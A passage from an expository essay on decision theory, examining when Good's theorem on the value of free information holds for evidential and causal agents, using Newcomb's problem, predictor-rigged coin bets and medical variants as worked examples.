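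We can find the exact step that fails by splitting each option's value between the two possible answers, as in the table for the coin bet:

| | Full | Empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, take one box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $0 = $0 | $990,000 |
| Refuse, take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 | 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 | $11,000 |
| Look, take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 | 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 | $11,000 |

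In the coin bet, looking let the agent take the best entry in each column. Those entries could be added together because every entry in a column used the same credence in that answer. An evidential agent weights each answer by its credence given the act, and in Newcomb's problem that credence changes from row to row. The best entries there are $990,000, which uses a credence of 0.99 that the box is full, and $990, which uses a credence of 0.99 that it is empty. They add up to $990,990, which is more than any row's total, so the proof's central inequality still holds. But looking is not worth $990,990, because no agent can have both credences at once.

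Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, explains the failure by looking at how credences change over time. An agent that is sure it will conditionalize expects its later credence in any proposition to equal its present one, on average. This need not be true of the conditional credences that an evidential agent uses to evaluate acts. Suppose that the agent's credence that the box is full is 0.5, because it has not decided what to do. This credence is 0.99 conditional on one-boxing and 0.01 conditional on two-boxing. Once the agent has looked, its credence that the box is full will be either 1 or 0, and conditioning on either act will no longer change it. The agent therefore expects both conditional credences to average 0.5 after it looks.

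The agent therefore expects to value taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000 later, but it now values them at $990,000 and $11,000. This violates what Arntzenius calls Weak Desire Reflection, the principle that if an agent will only be conditionalizing on new evidence, the value it now gives an act should equal the value it expects to give that act later.

### When the theorem holds for an evidential agent

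The previous section gave Schwarz's two conditions for the theorem in rough form. For an evidential agent, to suppose something is simply to conditionalize on it, so Schwarz can state them exactly. Let O be an outcome, described fully enough to settle everything the agent ultimately cares about. We can call the conditions the answer condition and the payoff condition:

Answer condition: c(e|N and A) = c(e|L), for every act A and answer e

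Payoff condition: c(O|N and A and e) = c(O|L and A and e), for every outcome O, act A and answer e

If the answer condition holds, every row of a table like the one above uses the same weights. If the payoff condition holds, an act is worth the same given an answer, whether or not the agent has learned that answer. If both hold, an agent that looks can take the best entry in each column, and Good's proof applies.

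Looking inside the opaque box meets the payoff condition. If the box is full, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000, whether or not the agent has looked. But looking fails the answer condition, because the agent's credence that the box is full is 0.99 given that it refuses to look and one-boxes, and 0.01 given that it looks.

The ordinary coin bet meets both conditions. Neither betting nor asking for the test is evidence about the coin, and the bet pays the same whether or not the agent has seen the test result.

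In Newcomb's problem, the decision to look is bad news because of the act that will follow it, but a decision to look can also be bad news in itself. Suppose that whoever places the coin tries to leave tails showing for an agent who will ask for the test and heads for one who won't, and succeeds 90% of the time in each case. If the agent doesn't ask, its credence in heads is 0.9, and the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. If it asks, its credence in heads starts at 0.1, and even a "yes" would raise that only to 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47, which is too low to justify betting. The agent would decline the bet after either answer, so asking is worth 0, and the agent would pay up to 0.7 to avoid the test. The answer condition fails because the agent's credence in "yes" is 0.73 if it doesn't ask and 0.17 if it does. Whether the agent goes on to bet is no further evidence about the coin.

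The conditions are sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. If asking for the test is evidence of heads, as in an earlier version of the coin bet, the answer condition also fails, but this only makes an evidential agent more inclined to look.

### Right and wrong predictions as states

A defender of the theorem could reply that evidential decision theory, too, can use fixed weights if we choose the states well. Savage's theory needs states that are independent of the acts, but it doesn't require us to read this causally. In Newcomb's problem, we can use "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the states. The predictor is equally accurate about both choices, so the agent's credence that the prediction is right is 0.99 whatever it does:

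| | Prediction right (0.99) | Prediction wrong (0.01) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

These are exactly the evidential values, and no weight in the table depends on the act. Good's algebra doesn't seem to require states that the agent can't influence, so the theorem apparently should cover this agent too.

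The choice of states needs some restriction, as an example from Arntzenius shows. A bettor is 90% confident that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox and must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees gains 1 if they win and loses 2 if they don't, while a bet on the Red Sox gains 2 if they win and loses 1 if they don't. If the states are "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", the Yankees bet has an expected value of 0.7 and the Red Sox bet −0.7, so the bettor should back the Yankees. If the states are "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet looks better in both, since it gains 2 instead of 1 or loses 1 instead of 2. That reasoning is bad because the bettor is much more likely to win by backing the Yankees. Requiring the states to be independent of the acts excludes this second pair, and the states "right" and "wrong" meet the requirement in Newcomb's problem.

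Schwarz shows that the theorem still fails. Good's formula for the value of looking weights each answer by the agent's present credence in it. An agent convinced that it will refuse the peek and take one box has a credence of about 0.99 that the box is full. If it saw the million, it would take both boxes and get $1,001,000. By Good's formula, looking would be worth about 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. This figure is wrong because the predictor knew about the peek. The agent's confidence that the box is full depends on its confidence that it won't look, so it can't use that credence to work out what looking is worth.

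To value the peek in Savage's form, we have to treat looking as an act with its own row in the table. An agent that looks will take both boxes, so it gets $1,000 if the prediction is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. Looking is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. This is the figure we started with, so an evidential agent still refuses to look when we put evidential decision theory in Savage's form.

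The peek also makes the states, "right" and "wrong", depend on the agent's act. Once the agent has seen a full box, the prediction is right if the agent takes one box and wrong if it takes both. The agent therefore needs a new pair of states to make its final choice, whereas Good's proof uses the same states throughout.

The trouble can arise even if the original states are independent of the acts in every sense. In Arntzenius's example, a perfect predictor tells the bettor, just before each bet, either "you will win" or "you will lose". An evidential bettor who hears "you will win" compares a gain of 1 on the Yankees with a gain of 2 on the Red Sox, while one who hears "you will lose" compares a loss of 2 on the Yankees with a loss of 1 on the Red Sox. Either way the bettor backs the Red Sox, and can foresee doing so.

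If the bettor could decline the announcement, listening would be worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7, compared with 0.7 for backing the Yankees without hearing it. An evidential bettor would therefore pay up to 1.4 not to be told. The bet neither affects nor provides evidence about who wins the game, but it is evidence about what the announcement will be. The bettor's credence that the announcement will be "You will win" is 0.9 given not listening and backing the Yankees, and 0.1 given listening. The answers have to be independent of the acts, and choosing states that are independent of the acts does not guarantee this.

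### A free test for a gene

Philosophers also discuss medical versions of Newcomb's problem, which do not need a predictor. Imagine a gene that causes both a habit of drinking coffee and a disease. Coffee itself is harmless. Everyone with the gene gets the disease, and nobody else does. The agent values drinking coffee at 1 and having the disease at −10. It knows that 80% of coffee drinkers have the gene, compared with 20% of abstainers, and its credences match these figures:

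V(coffee) = 1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7

V(abstaining) = 0.2 × (−10) = −2

An evidential agent abstains from coffee, although abstaining does not protect it from the disease. Suppose a clinic offers a free test for the gene. If the agent tests positive, its outcome is worth −9 with coffee and −10 without. If it tests negative, the values are 1 and 0. It will therefore drink coffee after either result. If 80% of coffee drinkers who took the test first also have the gene, then taking the test is worth −7. The agent will refuse the test and would give up as much as 5 to avoid it. The agent cares only about coffee and the disease, so it does not refuse out of dread of the diagnosis.

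The agent might refuse the test even if the result could help it medically. Suppose that a treatment, available with or without the test, reduces the loss from the disease from 10 to 5 but causes a loss of 4 for anyone without the gene. An untested agent still does best to abstain from coffee and go untreated, which is worth −2. A tested agent would drink coffee in any case and take the treatment only if it had the gene, which is worth 1 − 5 = −4 with the gene and 1 without it. Taking the test is therefore worth 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 1 = −3, which is less than −2, so the agent refuses.

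These figures depend on coffee remaining a sign of the gene among people who have taken the test. There is good reason to doubt that it would, because this agent's decision theory tells it to drink coffee after either result, so its drinking is little evidence about its genes. If taking the test is no sign of the gene, an agent that is sure it would otherwise abstain has a credence of 0.2 in having the gene whether or not it takes the test. Even without the treatment, the test is then worth 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1, which is better than the −2 from refusing it, so the agent takes the test. It refuses only if its credence in the gene, given that it takes the test, is above 0.3. The experimenter's warning guarantees that the correlation persists after the peek in Newcomb's problem, but in a medical case we would need evidence that it persists after the test.

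### The tickle defense

Defenders of evidential decision theory have a more general reply, the "tickle defense", which Arntzenius associates with Ellery Eells's 1982 work. They argue that the gene must produce the habit somehow, presumably by giving people a craving for coffee, and that an agent can notice whether it has the craving. Once the agent has taken the craving into account, it learns nothing more about the gene from drinking the coffee.

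Suppose the agent notices a craving for coffee, and 80% of people with the craving have the gene, whether or not they drink coffee. Without the treatment, drinking coffee is worth 1 − 8 = −7 and abstaining is worth −8, so the agent drinks coffee. The test would not change what the agent does, so the agent is indifferent to taking it. If the treatment is available, an untested agent's best option is to take it and drink coffee, which is worth 1 + 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−4) = −3.8. Taking the test first is worth −3, as before. The agent now accepts the test, which raises its expected utility by 0.8. The answer condition holds again, because the agent's credence in the gene is 0.8 whatever it does.

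This is a good reply when a cause affects the choice only through feelings that the agent can detect. It is weaker if the gene also affects something the agent can't observe, such as how readily the agent gives in to a craving, because giving in would then still be evidence of the gene. The reply is weakest in Newcomb's problem, where we can stipulate that the predictor is 99% accurate even about people who have examined their own inclinations carefully. Their choice remains correlated with the contents of the box whatever they notice about themselves.

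Jeffrey and Eells explored a related defense, in which the agent learns what it needs from its own deliberation. An agent that has just settled on one-boxing can recalculate in light of that decision. If it can already infer from the decision everything about the box that it could infer from the act, the act provides no further evidence, and the agent will now prefer to take both boxes. Skyrms doubts that deliberation would have this effect but grants it for the sake of argument, and asks whether an evidential agent should recalculate.

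Recalculating means taking in free information, so the agent may refuse to do it for the same reason it refuses the peek. If the predictor is as accurate about people who recalculate as about everyone else, an agent that adopts a policy of recalculating can expect to take both boxes and get $11,000, while an agent that sticks with its first calculation can expect $990,000. The tickle defense can therefore help an agent that already feels its craving, but an evidential agent that would have to check for a craving may prefer not to.

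## Skyrms's proof for causal decision theory

Unlike an evidential agent, a causal agent weights each state K by c(K) whatever the act, as Good's proof requires. Skyrms discussed the question in a 1982 paper, *Causal Decision Theory*, and argued in *The Value of Knowledge* that Good's theorem holds for causal agents in general.

### When act and state fix the outcome

In Savage's theory, an act is a function that takes each state to one outcome. Betting on heads, for example, takes "heads" to a gain of 1 and "tails" to a loss of 2. The first causal decision theories look different because they use conditionals. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 that an agent should weight each outcome by the probability that it would follow if the agent did the act, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea. If O stands for an outcome, their formula is:

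U(A) = Σ_O c(if I did A, O would follow) · V(O)

Skyrms shows how to turn this into Savage's theory. "If I did A, O would follow" is true in exactly the states that A takes to O, so the agent's credence in the conditional is its total credence in those states. The student deciding whether to study has a credence of 0.2 in "would pass either way" and 0.7 in "would pass only by studying", so their credence in "if I studied, I would pass" is 0.9. We can also build states out of conditionals. "Would pass only by studying" combines "if I studied, I would pass" with "if I didn't study, I would fail". Skyrms doesn't claim that we can translate every part of one theory into the other, but this much is enough for the proof to work unchanged, because the weights are the same for every act and each act has a fixed value in each state.

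The theorem therefore applies even when the agent's acts influence the outcome, as studying can influence whether the student passes. Suppose the student could find out for free which of the three states is true. A student who would pass either way should skip studying and get 5. One who would pass only by studying should study and get 1, and one who would fail either way should skip studying and get −2. With credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, finding out before choosing has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.5, compared with 0.1 for studying without finding out.

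### Outcomes left to chance

The formula with conditionals assumes that there is a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. If the world is indeterministic, there may be no such fact. The philosopher David Lewis therefore replaced the outcome in the conditional with a chance: "if I did A, the chance of O would be x". Skyrms gets the same generality by expanding Savage's formula. If C stands for a possible consequence, then:

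U(A) = Σ_K c(K) · Σ_C c(C|A and K) · V(C and A and K)

The inner sum is V(A and K) written out in full. Skyrms treats "if I did A, the chance of C would be x" as true in state K when c(C|A and K) = x, so one proof works for both formulas.

The proof has two conditions, which must hold for every consequence, act, state and answer. We can call them the utility condition and the chance condition:

Utility condition: V(C and A and K and e) = V(C and A and K)

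Chance condition: c(C|A and K and e) = c(C|A and K)

Under the utility condition, the answer makes no difference to how good a consequence is. Skyrms offers this as one precise sense in which the information is free. Under the chance condition, the agent may learn from the answer which state it is in, but learns nothing more about what an act would lead to in that state.

After learning e, a causal agent values an act at:

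Σ_K c(K|e) · Σ_C c(C|A and K and e) · V(C and A and K and e)

Given the two conditions, we can drop e from the last two factors. The inner sum is then V(A and K) again, and the whole expression becomes Σ_K c(K|e) · V(A and K). In Good's proof, the agent maximizes this quantity after each answer, so the rest of his argument follows.

Pruss's coin, again, is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. Suppose the agent can learn how it landed yesterday before betting on its next toss. This meets the chance condition, because a fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads next time however it landed yesterday. Yesterday's result matters only as evidence about which kind of coin it is.

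The condition would fail if we described the state only as "a coin of one kind or the other". The credence in heads on the next toss, given that state, is 0.75, but it rises to 5/6 if yesterday's toss landed heads. Skyrms takes such a failure to mean that someone has misapplied the theory, since a state should include everything that bears on the chances.

A fuller description of the state won't always help. If a crystal ball showed the agent how a fair coin was about to land, the agent's credence in heads would go to 1 or 0, although the chance would still be 0.5. Arntzenius avoids this problem by considering only evidence about the world up to the time of the act.

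### What the look is worth in Newcomb's problem

Let p again be the causal agent's credence that the opaque box is full. We can split the value of each act between the two answers that a look inside might give:

| | Full | Empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 × p | $0 | $1,000,000 × p |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 × p | $1,000 × (1 − p) | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |

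Taking both boxes is at least as good in each column, so an agent that looks and then picks the best entry still takes both boxes, as it would have without looking. Looking is therefore worth exactly zero, whatever p is, and the agent would pay nothing to look or to avoid looking. It may still care a great deal about what it sees, even though it can't use the information to choose better. If p is 0.5, it expects $501,000 before looking and either $1,001,000 or $1,000 afterward.

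Looking becomes valuable if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the experimenter adds a third option, leaving both boxes and accepting $400,000. With p at 0.5, an agent that doesn't look will take both boxes, for an expected $501,000. An agent that looks will take both boxes if the opaque one is full and the $400,000 if it is empty. Its expected return is 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $400,000 = $700,500, so the agent should pay up to $199,500 to look. A causal agent that knows its own habits will probably have a p closer to 0.01. It would accept the $400,000 without looking, and looking would raise its expected return by $6,010.

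An evidential agent would still want to avoid the look. Refusing to look and taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000 to it. If it looks, it will never take only the opaque box. If the predictor is equally good at foreseeing this, looking is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $400,000 = $406,010. The evidential agent would therefore pay up to $583,990 to avoid looking, whereas the causal agent would pay to look.

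The causal agent's preference here doesn't depend on whether looking is itself a sign of what is in the box. Looking is free and shows the agent which state it is in. If the agent is sure to choose correctly afterwards, it will take the best act for that state, and no act it might have chosen without looking could do better. Looking therefore does at least as well as not looking in every state, and so also on average, whatever weights we give the states.

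### When looking is itself evidence

Most evidence leaves some doubt about the state, and here the proof needs a further premise. Skyrms makes explicit the assumption that performing the experiment "cannot affect the state in any relevant way". A causal agent gets this for nothing, because a state consists of facts that its acts can't influence. But the proof also needs looking to be no evidence about the state:

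c(K|L) = c(K), for every state K

This premise enters Good's proof at the line that gives the value of looking:

U(L) = Σ_e c(e) · max_A Σ_K c(K|e) · V(A and K)

Here the agent chooses its final act by the credences c(K|e). But an agent that has looked normally knows that it has looked, so its credences will be c(K|L and e). Let A_e be the act that is best by those credences. The causal value of looking still weights the states by present credence:

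U(L) = Σ_K c(K) · Σ_e c(e|K and L) · V(A_e and K)

Suppose that the result of the test depends only on the state, so that c(e|K and L) = c(e|K). The formula then simplifies to:

U(L) = Σ_e Σ_K c(K and e) · V(A_e and K)

This matches Good's figure if A_e is also the best act under the weights c(K and e), which it must be if looking provides no evidence about the state. If looking does provide evidence, the agent evaluates looking with one set of credences but will choose with another, and the later choice may seem poor by its current credences.

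We can see how much this matters in the coin bet. The agent's present credence in heads is 0.5. Suppose its credence conditional on asking for the test is q. If q is between 0.2 and 0.9, the agent will bet only after a "yes", as in the original case, and the test is still worth 0.3. If q is below 0.2, it will decline after either result, and the test is worth nothing. If q is above 0.9, it will bet after either result, which is worth −0.5 by its present credences, so a causal agent should refuse the test. The premise can therefore be quite far from true without changing the test's value, but it can't simply be dropped.

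The premise is easy to miss because of its usual name, "act-state independence". *Learning the Value of Value Learning* lists act-state independence as a requirement of Good's theorem and describes it as failing when actions alter the relative probabilities of states. Pettigrew explains the term as meaning that performing the action does not affect the state, which is a causal claim. But the feature of Savage's theory that Pettigrew is describing is that the credence assigned to a world does not depend on which option we are evaluating. In Newcomb's problem, the causal claim is true, but the agent's credence in each state is very different conditional on one act than on the other.

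The utility and chance conditions also leave out that the agent has looked. They compare cases where e is true with cases in general, but after looking, the agent also knows that e is true. To exclude cases like the crime novel, where the knowledge itself is harmful, we would have to replace e with "L and e" in both conditions.

### What else the proof needs

Schwarz considers repairing Good's proof by using states that describe what each act would cause. Skyrms's argument "still looks hand-wavy" to him, and he writes that counterexamples suggest it is fallacious.

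His own attempt at a proof uses the two earlier conditions, one on the answers and one on the payoffs. For a causal agent, "on the supposition that I look" means "if I were to look", so the first condition requires that each answer would have the same probability whether or not the agent looked. The coin test fails this condition with Schwarz's fuller answers, such as "the test said yes, and I asked for it", which would be impossible if the agent hadn't asked. The failure is easy to miss because asking has no influence on how the test comes out, even when it is evidence of heads. Given this failure, it is not surprising that a causal agent might refuse the test.

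Schwarz finds another gap, in how Good's proof values choosing without looking. The proof assumes that U(N) = max_A U(A), meaning that going ahead without looking is worth as much as the best single act available. This is correct if the agent knows which act it will choose. But suppose two acts are tied and the agent can't tell which it will pick, while someone who can tell has arranged the payoffs to favor that pick. Going ahead could then be worth more than either act is worth by the agent's present credences. Schwarz says the assumption is harmless in evidential decision theory but can fail in causal decision theory.

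In April 2026, a commenter on Schwarz's post asked whether the formula for looking has the same problem, since choosing without looking is like asking a question with only one possible answer. The formula does seem to have it, because an answer can also leave two acts tied.

We can close these gaps with more premises. The choice whether to look must not be evidence about the state, the result of the look must depend only on the state, and the agent must know which act it will choose after each result and if it doesn't look. The formula for U(L) then reduces to Good's, U(N) is the value of the best single act, and the original inequality applies. Most ordinary cases, including the plain coin bet, meet these premises. Schwarz is right that the proof is incomplete without them, but its main idea still works with them. Skyrms's conclusion that the theorem holds "for the most general form of causal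 decision theory" is too strong unless they are added.

### Expecting to agree with one's later self

Arntzenius reaches a closely related result by asking how an agent expects its evaluations to change. He argues that causal agents satisfy Weak Desire Reflection, which evidential agents violate. Under this principle, an agent should expect new evidence, on average, to leave its valuation of an act unchanged. To defend the principle, Arntzenius imagines a friend who starts with your beliefs and values, then learns something they aren't allowed to tell you. The friend can only advise you what to do, and surely you should follow the advice. A later self who has learned more is in the same position as the friend.

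The proof that causal agents satisfy the principle is short if the act and the state together fix the outcome. Evidence can then change only the agent's credences in the states. An agent that is sure it will conditionalize expects those credences to stay the same on average. Since U(A) is a sum weighted by those credences, the agent expects U(A) to stay the same on average too.

For chancy outcomes, Arntzenius assumes that the agent knows what chance each outcome has given each act and state, and that no further fact about the world up to the time of the act would change those chances. He also assumes that the agent's credences match the chances it knows. Together, these assumptions serve the same purpose as Skyrms's chance condition.

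Let B be the act the agent would choose now, and let U_e(A) be the causal value of an act A after the agent learns e. By the principle, Σ_e c(e) · U_e(B) = U(B). After learning e, the agent will choose an act worth at least U_e(B). The average value of its later choices is therefore at least U(B), which is Good's inequality.

In Newcomb's problem with p = 0.5, a causal agent values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. It expects each value to stay the same, on average, after it looks.

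This argument also weights the answers by c(e), so it applies when the evidence arrives without the agent asking for it, or when asking for it gives the agent no evidence about the state. If q is 0.95 in the coin bet and the agent asks for the test, its credence in heads will average 0.95 across the possible results, although its present credence is 0.5.

### Does only causal decision theory value information?

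Arntzenius also checks James Joyce's version of causal decision theory, which uses "imaging". To image on an act, the agent moves its credence in each world where it doesn't perform the act to the most similar worlds where it does. The principle holds here too, provided new evidence doesn't change the proportions in which credence moves.

The table compares imaging with conditionalizing in Newcomb's problem, for an agent that thinks it equally likely to take one box or both:

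| World | Present credence | Conditional on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditionalizing on taking one box discards the worlds where the agent takes both boxes and scales up the credence in the rest, which makes a full box very likely. Imaging moves the credence in "both boxes, full" to "one box, full", and likewise for the empty box, so the total credence in a full box stays at 0.5.

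Michael Nielsen's *Only CDT Values Knowledge* (2024) proves that imaging is also necessary for the theorem. In Pettigrew's presentation, the result covers every "suppositional" decision theory. Such a theory converts an agent's credences into credences on the supposition that the agent performs an act, then uses these to calculate the act's expected utility. Evidential decision theory is one, because it supposes an act by conditionalizing on it. The agent can start with any credences and utilities, face any decision, and learn the true member of any finite partition. Nielsen shows that a theory satisfies Good's inequality in all of these cases if and only if the agent learns by conditionalizing and supposes by imaging.

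Imaging works because it treats each world separately. Imaging on an act after each possible answer and averaging the results, weighted by c(e), gives the same result as imaging on the act at the start. Conditionalizing on an act doesn't have this property, which is why the 0.99 in the table falls to an average of 0.5 after the agent looks in the box.

According to *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, causal theories based on states such as K use imaging relative to K. The agent keeps its credence in each state and spreads that credence over the outcomes the act might lead to in that state. Skyrms's formula has this form, and his chance condition keeps the spread the same when the agent gets new evidence.

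Nielsen's result is a strong argument against evidential decision theory for anyone who thinks a rational agent must always value free information. It is weaker as a guarantee about causal agents, because the inequality compares choosing after learning an answer with choosing before, and doesn't account for the possibility that the act of looking might itself be evidence.

Pettigrew separately questions how Nielsen measures the value of looking. Nielsen, like Skyrms, measures it by the utility the agent now expects its later self to expect from its choice. Pettigrew prefers to measure it by the utility the agent now expects that choice to produce.

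The agent's present and later expectations can differ when the possible answers overlap. Pettigrew imagines four equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a ring, where the agent will learn only that it is in the actual world or one of its two neighbors. It can then bet on whether its world's number is odd or even, gaining 4 if right and losing 6 if wrong. In world 1, it will learn that it is in world 4, 1 or 2, so it will bet on "even" and lose. The same thing happens in every world. The later self always expects to gain 2/3 from the bet, but the agent can already see that it will lose 6.

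For Savage's theory, the two measures agree whenever the answers are true and form a partition. For suppositional theories, Pettigrew needs one more assumption, about the plan of learning the answer and then taking the best act. The probabilities an agent gets by supposing that she follows this plan must equal the average of her suppositional probabilities after each answer, weighted by her present credence in that answer. If she regards following the plan as evidence about the state, she has reason to question those weights.

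## When a causal agent refuses free information

For a causal agent, the proof of Good's theorem requires the premise that looking is not itself evidence about the state. Maher (1990) showed in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* that if looking is symptomatic and the evidence it provides might influence what the agent does next, causal decision theory may recommend, before the look, against using causal decision theory for the later choice. An agent that knows it will use the theory anyway may then have reason to refuse a free observation.

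In the coin bet, for example, suppose that a predictor placed the coin heads up if it predicted that the agent would ask for the test, and tails up if it predicted that the agent wouldn't. The predictor is right 95% of the time in each case. The agent is undecided and thinks it is equally likely to ask or not, so its credence in heads is 0.5. As before, the bet gains 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails.

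If the agent asks for the test, it will know that it has asked, and its credence in heads will start from 0.95. A "yes" will raise that to 0.76/0.765, or about 0.99. A "no" will lower it only to 0.19/0.235, or about 0.81, which is still above the 2/3 at which the bet breaks even. So the agent will bet whatever the test says. If it doesn't ask, its credence in heads will fall to 0.05 and it will decline the bet, which is worth 0 to either kind of agent. They disagree about the value of asking:

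U(L) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5

V(L) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.85

A causal agent would pay up to 0.5 to avoid the test, and an evidential agent would pay up to 0.85 to have it.

The predictor has to be quite accurate for this to happen:

| Predictor's accuracy | What the agent does after asking | Causal value of asking | Evidential value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Bets only after "yes" | 0.30 | 0.40 |
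| 80% | Bets only after "yes" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 89% | Bets only after "yes" | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 91% | Bets after either result | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| 95% | Bets after either result | −0.50 | 0.85 |

At exactly 90%, a "no" leaves the credence in heads at 2/3, so the agent is indifferent between betting and declining. Above 90%, it bets after a "no" as well. By its present credences, betting after a "no" is worth 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × (−2) = −0.8, so the causal value drops abruptly by 0.8. The evidential value doesn't jump, because an evidential agent uses the same weights to value asking as those that make it indifferent at 90%.

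A less accurate predictor is enough to make a causal agent refuse if the test is weaker. Take the earlier test that comes out "yes" with probability 0.6 on heads and 0.4 on tails, which never leads the agent to bet without a predictor. With a predictor who is right 60% of the time, a "yes" raises the agent's credence in heads to 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, so the agent bets. By its present credences, taking the test is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−2) = −0.1. A causal agent refuses this test once the predictor's accuracy passes 4/7, or about 57%. But it will accept an offer to lift the cup and see the coin however accurate the predictor is, because it will then make the right choice in either state.

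### The earlier self and the later self

We can split the value of betting between the two test results, using first the weights c(K), by which a causal agent values asking, and then the weights c(K|L and e), by which it will choose afterwards:

| Value of betting | "Yes" | "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by credences before choosing | 0.30 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Weighted by credences given that the agent asks | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

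In both rows, betting is the better choice after a "yes". After a "no", the agent's earlier self wants to decline and its later self wants to bet. The earlier self foresees this and expects the later self to choose badly.

The earlier self also knows about the predictor, so its credence in heads, conditional on asking, is already 0.95. It ignores that figure when it values asking, because asking can't change how the coin landed. The later self knows that it has asked, so it has to use the figure.

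Dziurosz-Serafinowicz expresses the conflict as a ratio between old and new credences. Let A_e be the act the agent will choose after asking and hearing e. Then the causal value of asking is:

U(L) = Σ_e c(e|L) · Σ_K [c(K)/c(K|L)] · c(K|L and e) · V(A_e and K)

Without the ratio in square brackets, this expression would equal the average value that the later self will place on its own choice. In the coin bet, the ratio is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, for heads and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for tails. The earlier self therefore gives a loss on tails 19 times as much weight, relative to a win on heads, as the later self will. If the act of looking is no evidence about the state, the ratio is 1 for every state and the two selves agree.

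An evidential agent has no such conflict here. It uses c(K|L) to evaluate asking, which is the average of the credences c(K|L and e) that it may have later, weighted by how likely each result is if it asks. The conflict over the peek in Newcomb's problem arises instead because the final act is evidence about what is in the box.

Agents more commonly distrust their later selves because they expect those selves to make mistakes. Skyrms imagines a prisoner of the *Star Trek* villain Khan. The prisoner firmly believes that Khan is about to implant a "mindworm" that will make the prisoner conditionalize on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and so has an obvious reason to avoid the experiment. In the coin bet, however, the later self conditionalizes correctly and then follows causal decision theory exactly.

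Before the test, the agent would still prefer someone else to make the final choice. Suppose it could leave that choice to a friend who knows nothing about the predictor, starts with a credence of 0.5 in heads, and hears only the test result. The friend would bet after a "yes" and decline after a "no", so the test would be worth 0.3 and the agent would ask for it. In this sense, causal decision theory recommends against its own later use. If the agent could control its later choices, it would not need the friend, and Maher shows that causal decision theory would then never recommend against a free observation.

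Arntzenius's maxim, taken from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien", is that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Our causal agent can refuse the test without violating this maxim. After refusing, it will think that the coin almost certainly shows tails, and it will be glad that it isn't about to bet on heads. But it can also foresee that if it asked for the test, it would be glad to have asked.

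The refusal also depends on the agent being undecided. If it were 70% sure that it would ask, its credence in heads would be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. Betting regardless of the test result would then be worth 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × (−2) = 0.04, and the agent would ask. An agent that leaned towards refusing would have a credence in heads below 0.5 and would value asking at less than −0.5.

### Professor Finkelstein's experiment

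Maher's example replaces the predictor with a psychologist, Professor Finkelstein. In Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's simplified version, a participant faces a black box and a white box, each with a quarter inside. The participant can bet that the quarter in the black box lies heads up. A winner keeps both quarters and a loser pays $1, so the participant values these outcomes at 1 and −2. Before deciding whether to bet, the participant may look in the white box but not in the black one. Finkelstein is fairly good at predicting who will look, and if he predicted that this participant would, he left the black box's quarter heads up.

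The participant starts with a credence of 0.5 that the black box's quarter is heads up. In the first case, this credence is 0.6 on the supposition that the participant looks. A participant who looks is equally likely to see heads or tails in the white box. Seeing heads would raise the credence to 0.8 and seeing tails would lower it to 0.4, so the participant would bet only after seeing heads.

These figures imply that the participant has a 2/3 probability of seeing heads in the white box if the black box's quarter is heads up, and a 1/4 probability if it is tails up. The causal expected value of looking is therefore 0.5 × 2/3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/4 × (−2), or about 0.08. Staying ignorant and declining the bet is worth 0, so a causal participant looks.

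Dziurosz-Serafinowicz then raises Finkelstein's reliability to 90% and calculates that looking is worth about −0.78, so a causal participant should refuse. The conclusion is right, but the figure is wrong because the calculation leaves the later credences at 0.8 and 0.4, each equally likely, which average 0.6. If an agent's credence in heads is 0.9 on the supposition that it looks, it must expect its later credences to average 0.9 on the same supposition.

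We can repair the example by keeping the probabilities of 2/3 and 1/4 for what the participant sees. The credence in heads is then 0.96 after seeing heads in the white box and 0.8 after seeing tails. The participant bets either way, so looking is worth −0.5, as in the coin bet. A causal participant now refuses to look once Finkelstein's reliability exceeds 9/11, or about 82%. An evidential participant is willing to look, since at 90% reliability looking is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7.

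### Taking one box to avoid a bet

Maher also argues that causal decision theory may favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the agent knows that it will go on using the theory afterwards. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the agent's credence that the opaque box is full, but only if nothing else depends on the choice.

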